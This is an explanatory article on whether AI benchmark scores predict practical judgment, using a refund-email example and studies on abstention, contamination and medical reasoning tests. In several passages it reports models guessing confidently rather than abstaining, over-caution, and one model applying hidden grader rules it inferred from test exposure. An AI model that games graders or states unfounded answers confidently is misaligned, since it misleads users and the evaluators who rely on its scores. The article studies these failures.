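# How well capability benchmarks predict practical judgment in deployed AI

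## What benchmarks score and what practical judgment requires

A capability benchmark is a standardized test for artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers publish scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and buyers and regulators use them to choose or assess systems. Most of the best-known benchmarks are exam-style, meaning that each is a fixed set of complete questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Users seldom send a model questions of that kind. Their requests come up in the course of work, include irrelevant material, leave out facts, and sometimes contain a mistake in the question itself. Practical judgment means deciding how to handle such a request by working out what in it matters, whether it has an answer, and whether its assumptions hold. How well benchmark scores predict practical judgment is disputed,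 partly because people use the word "predict" to mean different things.

### How an exam-style benchmark works

An exam-style benchmark consists of items, an answer key and a marking rule. GPQA Diamond, a common test of graduate-level science, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a set-up in which software shuffles the answer options, the model writes a letter to a file, and a program awards a point only if that letter exactly matches the key. Accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of items, so 150 correct answers give 75.8%. Experts in the relevant field score about 65%, and non-experts with web access about 34%. A leaderboard then ranks models by accuracy.

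A benchmark score depends on whether a model has to answer a question correctly once or every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Headline scores usually use the more lenient rule.

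*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work goes into making questions fit for this kind of marking. It contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest call for a short exact answer, which a second AI model compares with the key. Questions had to be "precise, unambiguous, solvable, and non-searchable" and could not be open-ended. The organizers first tried each question on leading models and threw out those the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions for human review.

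Early in 2025 the best score on the full set was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since scored 53%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of that model. The comparison is a little unfair to the older models, since the organizers had picked questions that models of that generation failed. But scores have also climbed on older exams. Leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, a set of some 14,000 college-level questions, when Phan and colleagues wrote. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described GPQA as clearly saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models.

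Phan and colleagues write that a high score on their benchmark would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. More generally, performance on one kind of task may not carry over to another. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the abilities of current systems "jagged" because these systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at others that look simpler.

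### The same task as a request and as an exam question

Suppose the manager of a kitchenware shop forwards an email thread to an AI model and asks, "What refund is this customer due under our returns policy?" Most of the thread's 31 messages are about a late courier, a colleague's holiday and a $20 voucher for a different order. One message gives the price of the customer's coffee machine, $240, and another confirms that the customer returned it on 14 March. The thread also includes the policy, which allows a full refund up to 30 days after purchase, half the price from day 31 to day 90, and nothing after that. No message gives the purchase date. In message 22, head office tells all its shops that it has withdrawn the policy for returns from 1 March onwards and will send new terms separately.

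A good reply is short. The old policy does not cover this return (see message 22), and calculating the refund requires the new terms and probably the purchase date, neither of which is in the thread. A helpful reply might also include the refund under the old terms, which would have been $240, $120 or nothing, depending on the purchase date.

Here is the same task as an exam author would write it:

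> A shop refunds the full price of goods returned up to 30 days after purchase, half the price from day 31 to day 90, and nothing after that. A customer bought a coffee machine for $240 on 2 February and returned it on 14 March of the same year. What refund is due? (A) $0 (B) $60 (C) $120 (D) $240

The machine came back after about 40 days, so the answer is C. The question's author has already reduced 31 messages to the few relevant facts, supplied the date, and established that the policy applies. The author has also decided that the right response is a sum of money and that one of four sums is correct. The model only has to count the days and apply the rule.

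An exam author can restore some of the difficulty, for instance by adding an irrelevant sentence or a fifth option, "cannot be determined". But the fifth option is a strong hint that the question may have no answer, and the manager's email contains no such hint. Exam authors remove ambiguity because a program needs an answer key to mark a question, and a question whose answer depends on how the reader interprets it has no key.

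### Triage, abstention and premise checking

*Relevance triage* is sorting the information that should change an answer from the information that should not. Message 22 should change the answer about the refund, but the voucher should not. A model can fail at this even when it has all the knowledge and reasoning skill the task needs. It can correctly subtract $20 from $240 and still give the wrong answer, because the voucher belongs to another order. Following instructions is not enough either, because the manager did not say which messages to read. If she had written "go by the policy below and ignore the rest", a perfectly obedient model would have skipped the message that mattered most.

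*Abstention* is declining to give a definite answer when the question cannot be answered or the model does not know the answer. A model may not know a point of consumer law that a lawyer could look up, and more knowledge would fix that. But neither general knowledge nor reasoning skill can supply a purchase date that exists only on a till receipt. If the model guesses the date, it will produce a precise but unfounded figure even if its arithmetic is flawless. Following the manager's request literally encourages this mistake, because the manager asked for an amount. When a model can ask someone a question during a task, a more useful option is *asking for help*, which means stopping to request information that it cannot find or infer.

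Abstention is easily confused with refusal on safety grounds. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam because of Anthropic's protective policies. Its standing on benchmarks fell markedly where testers scored refusals as failures. Such refusals come from safeguards against misuse and are not evidence that the model recognized the limits of its knowledge.

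*Premise checking* is noticing and saying that a question assumes something false or meaningless. The manager's question assumes that the returns policy is still in force. A model might correctly say that the policy no longer applies if she asked directly, but might still calculate a refund under it if she didn't. Such a model has the relevant knowledge, and its arithmetic may be faultless. Its mistake is following the instruction "under our returns policy" to the letter.

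The opposite error is *over-caution*, which means declining, doubting or asking when a plain answer was possible. If the thread included the purchase date and left out message 22, the answer would be $120, and a model that still wanted the manager to confirm the policy would be wasting her time. This version of the thread is a *full-information control*, the same task with nothing missing or misleading. Testers need it because a model that declined every request would otherwise look excellent at abstaining. They also need it to find out why a model failed the original. If the model gets the control wrong as well, it may be bad at counting days. If it gets the control right but also gives the manager a confident $120 for the original, the failure is one of judgment.

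Judgment still depends partly on the skills that exams measure. To notice that the purchase date is missing, a model has to work out that the refund depends on it, which takes the same reading of the policy as the exam question. A model too weak to answer the exam question would probably miss the gap. This is a reason to expect high scorers to judge better, at least until models have more than enough skill for the requests people send them. However, ordinary exam marking gives no credit for a blank answer, which rewards guessing.

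Exams can also measure a little of a model's judgment if their designers ask for it. Phan and colleagues had models state their confidence in each answer, from 0% to 100%, and compared it with how often they were right. The root-mean-square gap was above 70 percentage points for every model tested, so the models were mostly confident even though most of their answers were wrong. Some of that gap must come from the organizers' choice of questions that models get wrong, which lowers accuracy without lowering confidence. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Still, accuracy scores alone would have shown that the exam was hard but not that the models were overconfident.

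### Three things that "predict" can mean

Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on an exam of refund questions. Given 100 messy threads like the manager's, they handle 20, 35 and 40 well. Whether the exam predicted their judgment depends on what one means by "predicted".

One claim, that the level of a score predicts the level of judgment, is false here, since 90% on the exam goes with 40 threads out of 100. Few people would defend the claim explicitly, but a buyer who reads a score of 90% as "ready for the shop floor" is relying on it. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, argues that benchmarks are much better for comparing models than for certifying that one is fit for use. Hong (2026) gives a recent example in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Six models tried real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee,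 including the two at the top of its capabilities index.

A weaker claim is that models rank in the same order on both, as the three invented models do. That is enough for someone choosing between two models, and the history of benchmarks gives the claim some support. Koyejo cites work from 2019 in which researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), reports that rankings held even when researchers retrained the models on ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

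It is unclear how far the ImageNet result applies to practical judgment, because the new test used harder examples of the same task, while working through a muddled email thread is a different task from taking an exam. Hardt also doubts that model rankings are as stable for language models. They train on vast and largely unknown collections of web text, so one model may outrank another because it has seen more material resembling the test. Retraining every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them can correct for this, but public leaderboards don't include that step.

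Anyone who hopes to improve judgment by raising benchmark scores relies on the most demanding claim, that a gain in score brings a gain in judgment. Suppose the developer of the middle model trains it on more exam questions. Its score rises from 75% to 85%, but it still handles 35 threads out of 100. The three models rank in the same order as before, even though the middle model's judgment has not improved. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts vocabulary because both grow with age, but giving a child larger shoes would not improve their vocabulary. Among AI models, size and training budget might similarly raise both scores and judgment. A correlation across models therefore cannot establish the claim. Establishing it requires comparing the same model before and after some change or, better, running an experiment that makes the change deliberately and tests both abilities.

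### Two kinds of validity

In testing, *construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. That ability is the "construct", and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that it cannot be measured directly, as height can. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading". Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, gives GPQA as an example. A score of 87% was taken as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning" on the basis of 448 multiple-choice questions in three subjects (the full set, which includes the Diamond subset). In Reuel's view, the questions do not test reasoning at all.

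Tests of judgment have to meet the same standard. Different tests of one ability should broadly agree with each other (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). This makes a close match between exam scores and judgment scores hard to interpret. If scores on a set of refund threads followed exam scores almost perfectly, that could mean that systems that do well on exams also judge well, but it could equally mean that the threads were too tidy and only tested arithmetic again.

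*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a test score predicts an outcome outside the test. A test can have it without construct validity, so an exam that involves no judgment may still predict judgment, as shoe size predicts vocabulary in children. The natural outcome to measure is the *user outcome*, which is what the person using the model gets right or achieves, rather than what the model says. Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, sees no way to learn how useful models are except by measuring their effects on actual users. In the shop, the user outcome is the refund the customer receives, which depends on the manager as well as the model. The model may mention in the fourth paragraph of a long reply that the policy was withdrawn, and a busy manager may miss it and pay out $120.

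## Theory: why exam scores can rise without better judgment

An exam-style benchmark could fail to track practical judgment for three reasons. Ordinary marking rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. Question writers cut out the material that calls for judgment. Developers who compete on a score may raise it faster than they improve the ability it is meant to measure. But judging well may take the same general ability as passing exams, in which case judgment would improve even if nobody worked on it directly.

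### Why a guess beats a blank

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares language models to students in an exam. A student who doesn't know an answer and loses nothing by getting it wrong should guess. Most benchmarks mark models in the same way, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher on average even when *p* is 1%. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best response under this rule, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. In its example of two similar models, Model A indicates when it is unsure and never states a falsehood, but Model B gets a higher score by always guessing.

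A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining still earns 0. The expected score for answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

If an examiner wants models to answer only when their confidence is above some threshold *t*, answering at exactly *t* should have an expected score of zero. With a penalty of *L* for a wrong answer, this means *t* − (1 − *t*) × *L* = 0, so *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

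Suppose that in the kitchenware shop's email thread, head office never withdrew the returns policy and only the purchase date is missing. The refund is $240, $120 or nothing, depending on the date, and a model might put the chance of $120 at 40%. Under ordinary marking, replying "$120" earns 0.4 points on average, while asking for the date earns nothing. If the examiner wants answers only from models that are more than 75% sure, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) Replying "$120" now earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so the model does better to ask, which still earns 0.

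| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 40% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary marking) | 0 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Few benchmarks impose such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the software-repair test SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses AI models to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that admits ignorance might score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors might score 5 or 6.

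In 2026 *Nature* published a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which compares two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong on 76.8% of the questions, while GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% and was wrong on 20.8%. o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

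The proof assumes a test-taker that maximizes its score. Whether it applies to real models depends on how strongly developers tune them for accuracy. Developers are certainly under some pressure to do so, because they choose data, designs and training methods partly by benchmark results, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often uses the same right-or-wrong rule. But they can resist this pressure. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it often declined to answer, which lowered its accuracy.

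Resisting the incentive to guess can lower a model's accuracy, however. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. With GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers on SimpleQA from about 44% of the questions to about 14%, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. Accuracy also fell for the other three leading 2025 models in the test. A developer competing on accuracy alone would leave the safeguard out. Stating the marking rule in the question helped somewhat, since the models abstained more as the stakes rose. But with stakes equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

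More knowledge reduces errors even in a model that always guesses, because each additional right answer replaces a wrong one, but it cannot remove every error. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some real-world questions are unanswerable, whatever a model's size or reasoning ability.

### What question writers leave out

A penalty for wrong answers would encourage a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. But if every exam question included the facts needed to answer it, the penalty would do much less to teach the model to notice when a fact is missing, such as a purchase date.

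Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies three psychological theories of test validity to language models. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that an ability such as reasoning gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with tasks and other abilities, and that a test of reasoning is valid if its scores fit that network. Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane focused instead on the conclusions people draw from a test, and asked for evidence to support each one. Denny Borsboom set a stricter standard, requiring that the ability really exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

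By Borsboom's standard, an exam without flawed questions cannot measure the skill of spotting flaws, because a model that notices missing facts and one that overlooks them could get identical marks. Kane's approach helps locate the weak step in the reasoning. A correct answer to the refund question, with the date supplied, is evidence that a model can apply a returns policy. Concluding that it can also handle the manager's inbox assumes that the inbox resembles the exam, but the exam's author has removed much of what makes the inbox different. Testing specialists call this *construct underrepresentation*, meaning that the test leaves out part of the ability. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark can yield the same score every time and still cover too little of the ability.

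A model can become more useful in practice without judging any better. Suppose that 70% of a shop's requests are as complete and accurate as exam questions, and 30% have something missing or mistaken. A model handles 80% of the clean requests and 30% of the flawed ones well, or 65% overall. After more exam training, it handles 90% of the clean requests well but still only 30% of the flawed ones, or 72% overall. Staff would notice the improvement and might well trust the model more with the flawed requests, even though it handles them no better than before.

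*Measuring what Matters* gives an idea of how benchmark designers work. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 articles published between 2018 and 2024 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark.

| Practice | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Define the ability they aim to measure | 78.2% |
| Use a contested definition (among those that give one) | 47.8% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
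| Mark at least partly by exact match with a key | 81.3% |
| Use statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| Present evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |

The figures for real-world tasks and exact matching matter most for judgment, because test writers who need an answer key tend to choose questions that are already well defined. But the evidence is indirect, because the published counts do not cover unanswerable questions or false assumptions. The reviewers also agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article, so the decimal places in these figures are not very reliable.

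An exam graded by exact matching can still include flawed questions, because its answer key can list "I don't know" as the correct response. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* mentions BBQ, a test of social bias that does this for many questions, including one that asks which of two people seen fleeing an explosion planted the bomb. Most of the popular benchmarks do not do this.

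Clean questions can hide weaknesses in the skill an exam tests. The American mathematics contest AIME does not allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. *Measuring what Matters* warns that a good score on such questions would not predict performance with larger numbers, which give language models trouble. The lack of statistical testing also means that an apparent gain may be due to chance. For a model scoring 75% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the usual 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way.

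Still, an exam that requires no judgment may predict it. On Cronbach and Meehl's view, whether it does depends on how closely judgment is related to the abilities the exam tests.

### When the score becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks and cites as an early warning sign that GPT-4 could supply a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the questions.

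*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes leaks from training towards a test. In a leak, often called contamination, a benchmark's questions or answers get into the training data. A developer who trains towards a test may never see its questions, but may write similar ones for practice or tune the model to the answer format. Both can happen without bad faith. Leaks can occur because developers collect training text from the web, where test questions circulate. *Measuring what Matters* observes that if researchers keep whichever methods do best on a popular benchmark, those methods gradually become specialized to it.

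*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checked four base models, which are models that developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, for leaked test questions. Each model was given a few solved examples and a test question, then allowed to keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same tests, along with answers that were not in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval and 35% of GPQA's main set. When the paper recalculated the scores, counting every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first among the four models to last. MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost 1.5, and Hy3-preview-Base lost 1.3.

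This correction is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. It also misses any leaked question that a model does not reproduce word for word. Even so, the experiment is good evidence both that leaks can overturn a ranking and that some high scores owe little to them.

Training towards a test is harder to detect, because the model has no test questions to recite. One sign is a fall in performance when researchers make small changes to familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that such changes to 89 programming tasks lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the fall may be because the altered tasks are harder. Kimi scored higher than DeepSeek on both versions, so either version would have led to the same choice between them.

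Kimi-K3.1-Pro's behaviour also suggests that exposure to a test can harm judgment directly. One of its tasks was to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and the instructions didn't mention vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it gave all four of the ranges that a hidden marking program checks. During normal work it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. In an earlier experiment, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro kept applying the rule. The equivalent mistake in the kitchenware shop would be to read head office's message and still calculate the refund under the old policy.

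Nobody can yet measure reliably how much of a given score comes from leaks. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable detection method. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks indirectly. They had copies of a model delete parts of an exam question, reword it and add irrelevant material, then gave the combined results to another copy to answer. Several models sometimes did better with these garbled versions than with one faithful version, and the researchers suspect that the fragments helped the models recall the test. The result is suggestive at best, because it rests on 100 questions from a single benchmark and because several garbled versions may together preserve a detail that the supposedly faithful one dropped.

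The main danger in tracking progress over time is that scores and skill grow at different rates. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination causes this and that easy questions are more likely to leak than hard ones written by specialists. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that the distortion also changes over time. A newer model's lead over an older one may therefore partly reflect more exposure to the test. Contamination can also affect tests of judgment. For example, a model could learn to abstain on a published set of unanswerable questions and still guess when a real customer's details are missing.

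### The case for judgment improving anyway

These mechanisms may be too weak to separate exam scores from judgment. Noticing that the purchase date is missing takes the same reading of the policy as answering the exam question, so a capable model should not need practice with incomplete questions. It can also notice a false assumption that contradicts something it knows or has just read. To ignore the $20 voucher, the model has to understand what determines the refund, which the exam question also tests. On this view, exams test most of the ability needed to handle flawed requests, even though they leave such requests out.

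Human psychology offers some support for using exam scores to predict judgment. Freiesleben describes the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted account that arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy with a general factor at the top. This factor explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If language models have something similar, an exam with no flawed questions could be a good guide to judgment. Researchers have found a strong common factor in models' benchmark results, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* concludes that it appears to be a proxy for model size.

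Right-or-wrong marking does not necessarily ruin judgment either. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about its own uncertainty, so a model that guesses in an exam may still have the information it needs to abstain elsewhere. Changing a few words in the instructions took GPT-5-mini from declining most questions to declining almost none. A developer might hope for a similar effect in the other direction, but the four leading models still answered too often when the instructions set a high penalty for errors.

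The link between exam results and judgment in people may depend partly on experience that models lack. Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, whereas developers judge models mainly by exams. Freiesleben also cautions that theories of human ability may not carry over to language models. Some studies have found models with very high reasoning scores and very low working memory, a combination that would be unexpected under those theories. OpenAI says that a model doesn't have to be large to be intelligent enough to avoid confident falsehoods. If so, abstaining well must depend on more than general ability.

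Much of the disagreement arises because what a model can notice differs from what it does by default. General ability may be enough for a model to notice that the purchase date is missing, but whether it then asks for the date or fills in a plausible one may depend more on what its training rewarded.

### What each side predicts

If general ability determines judgment, models with higher exam scores should be better at triage, abstention and premise checking. When they fail on a flawed request, they should usually fail the full-information control as well, because they would lack the skill to do the task. Anything that makes a model more capable, including practice on exam questions, should also improve its judgment.

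The scoring argument predicts a narrower failure, in which models answer when they ought to abstain or ask for help, even on tasks whose controls they pass. Training with right-or-wrong rewards should make this failure worse while accuracy rises. Researchers can test that prediction with sets of unanswerable questions such as AbstentionBench. Clearly warning a model that errors have serious consequences should reduce the failure somewhat. But the argument gives no reason to expect models to be bad at picking out what is relevant, because right-or-wrong marking rewards that skill in any exam that includes irrelevant material.

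If the main problem is that exams contain no flawed questions, models should show weaknesses in all three kinds of judgment. Two models with the same exam score could differ widely in judgment, depending on their other training. Training on flawed requests should also help where more training on requests without flaws does not.

If leaked questions or training towards the test raise exam scores, the gains should shrink on new or altered questions, which researchers can check without measuring judgment. Exams that models cannot have seen should also predict judgment better than old public ones.

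Both sides could be right about different models. Weak models might mishandle flawed requests because they don't see the flaw, while strong models might do so because they have learned to answer anyway. Judgment would then improve quickly with exam scores at first, but level off as scores kept rising. A study that mixed weak and strong models could find a high overall correlation even if higher scores no longer brought better judgment among the strong models.

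## Experiments on relevance: telling what matters from what does not

Exams reward ignoring irrelevant material whenever a question includes it, so models that score well should be fairly good at ignoring details such as a voucher for a different order. Researchers have tested this mainly in medicine, where doctors often have to decide whether a new fact should change their minds, and in arithmetic, where it is easy to add a sentence that doesn't affect the answer. The results conflict, even for the same model, and much of the conflict comes from differences in what the tests give credit for.

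### The script concordance test

Medical schools use the script concordance test to examine how well students weigh new information. The examinee reads a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, then rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). An answer of 0 means that the finding makes no difference. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, stress that examinees should not choose 0 just because they have no opinion. Novices find it hard to say that a finding doesn't matter in a given case, because that takes experience.

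Suppose a man has sudden chest pain and his doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then finds that pressing on the man's ribs makes the pain worse. This suggests a strained muscle but doesn't rule out a clot, so experts may reasonably differ. Of ten experts, six choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2. An answer's credit is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

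| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| −1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

An examinee's score is the average credit over all the questions, as a percentage. Even the experts would not score 100%. A randomly chosen member of this panel would earn, on average, 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77 points. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports that, on a 70-question test, medical students averaged 51.6%, doctors training in the specialty 71.2% and specialists 76.7%. A score of 68% on such a test is therefore much better than it looks to anyone used to ordinary exams.

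The rule gives little or no credit for overreacting. If eight of ten experts consider a finding irrelevant (0), one chooses −1 and one chooses +1, an answer of 0 earns the full point. A slight change of mind (−1 or +1) earns 0.125, and a strong one earns nothing.

### Ten models against students and doctors

McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, tested ten models on 750 of these questions. The questions came from ten datasets covering several specialties and countries. Nine of the datasets had never been released, so the models had probably not seen the answers. The study compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors training in a specialty) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, gives the scores of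 five models.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Models matched or beat the students on several component tests but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, found the same pattern with four models.

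Both versions contrast these scores with models' much higher scores on multiple-choice medical exams. That contrast is weak evidence, because experts also score well below 100% on script concordance tests. The ranking of the models is more informative. The earlier version notes that o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, did worse than GPT-4o on this test but better on other medical benchmarks. A buyer who used those benchmarks to choose between the two would have picked the one that was worse at weighing new evidence. Long reasoning can't fully explain o1-preview's lower score, though, since o3 also reasons at length and came first.

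The models' most common mistake was overreaction. Those trained to reason at length chose −2 and +2 too often and "Underused the 0 response", a phrase from the study quoted in Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*. *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, an article in the student newspaper The Gateway based on an interview with McCoy, reports that 30% of the questions contained red herrings and that models treated these as significant about 90% of the time. Four of the five possible answers are non-zero, so random guessing would produce this mistake 80% of the time. If the newspaper's figure is right, the models did worse than chance at recognizing irrelevant findings.

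McCoy blames training that favours confident, helpful replies. Exams may contribute too. Exam questions usually include a finding because it is a clue, so a model trained on thousands of them may learn to treat every new finding as one. The scores don't directly support either explanation. A model might also overrate a finding because it lacks knowledge of the disease, in which case more medical knowledge would help.

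### Is agreement with experts the right standard?

A panel's opinion is a reasonable standard when nobody can say for certain what the right answer is, but the panel can be wrong. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students’ clinical reasoning*, an account of using the test at a medical school, reports that reviewers rejected a surprising number of apparently good questions because the experts disagreed. Some of the questions turned out to be ambiguous, and on others some of the experts were "simply wrong". If most of a panel were mistaken, a model that answered correctly would lose credit.

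The scoring rule also rewards predicting the most popular opinion, which is a slightly different skill from good judgment. In the example of the man with chest pain, an examinee who guessed the majority view would earn a full point, while the experts averaged 0.77. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* discusses a criticism by Lineberry and colleagues, who argued that defaulting to 0, or "no change", could inflate a score. The paper urges caution about their result because it came from a single set of scores marked against a panel of only eight experts, and important exams need at least 15 for reliable scores. But if the criticism is even partly right, a developer could raise a model's score by training it to answer "no change" more often, even if the model got no better at spotting irrelevant findings.

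These problems are smallest when the panel is nearly unanimous. Reasonable experts can differ over whether rib pain counts slightly against a clot, so a model that disagrees with six of them may be right. A model that greatly changes its diagnosis because of a fact almost every expert ignores is probably wrong. McCoy and colleagues' finding about red herrings is therefore stronger evidence of poor triage than the models' overall scores.

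### Adding irrelevant sentences to solvable problems

Experiments that use arithmetic problems don't need a panel. Researchers take problems with known answers, add a sentence to each that doesn't affect the answer, and count how many more mistakes a model makes than on the original problems, which serve as the full-information control.

Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to school mathematics problems and found large falls in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added clauses that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. One problem about counting kiwis mentions that five of them were smaller than average, and several models subtracted the five. On this test, called GSM-NoOp, accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points for some models. It fell by about 17 points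 for o1-preview, the strongest model of the time, which still failed on some problems that it could otherwise solve.

Giving newer, more capable models longer to think doesn't reliably fix the problem. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models very simple counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers. Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted the longer they reasoned, whereas OpenAI's o-series models largely resisted the distractions. Both companies' models did well on exams at the time, so the difference suggests that distractibility depends on how a developer trains a model as well as on how capable it is.

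Medical versions of the experiment have had broadly similar results. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager et al., 2024) tested models based on Meta's Llama 2, which are now very old, on the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal conditions. The models' accuracy depended on the order and amount of information they received. Extra test results could make a diagnosis worse, although they shouldn't hurt a reader who can set aside what doesn't matter.

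More capable models do seem better at resisting another misleading cue, a patient's own wrong guess about the illness. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* compared simulated consultations with and without such a guess. The wrong guess lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 26 for the small Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, but by only 7 to 9 for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This fits the idea that the ability exams measure also protects a model from being misled. Even so, 47% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors in the misleading consultations matched the patient's guess, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

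### Newer models and real hospital notes

In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) brought the script concordance format closer to ordinary work by building 194 cases, with 787 questions, from the notes of real emergency patients. The model receives evidence in steps. At each step, it scores how the evidence affects one diagnosis, then ranks the full list of three to five. Two emergency physicians answered the questions independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The updated paper covers eight models, including GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

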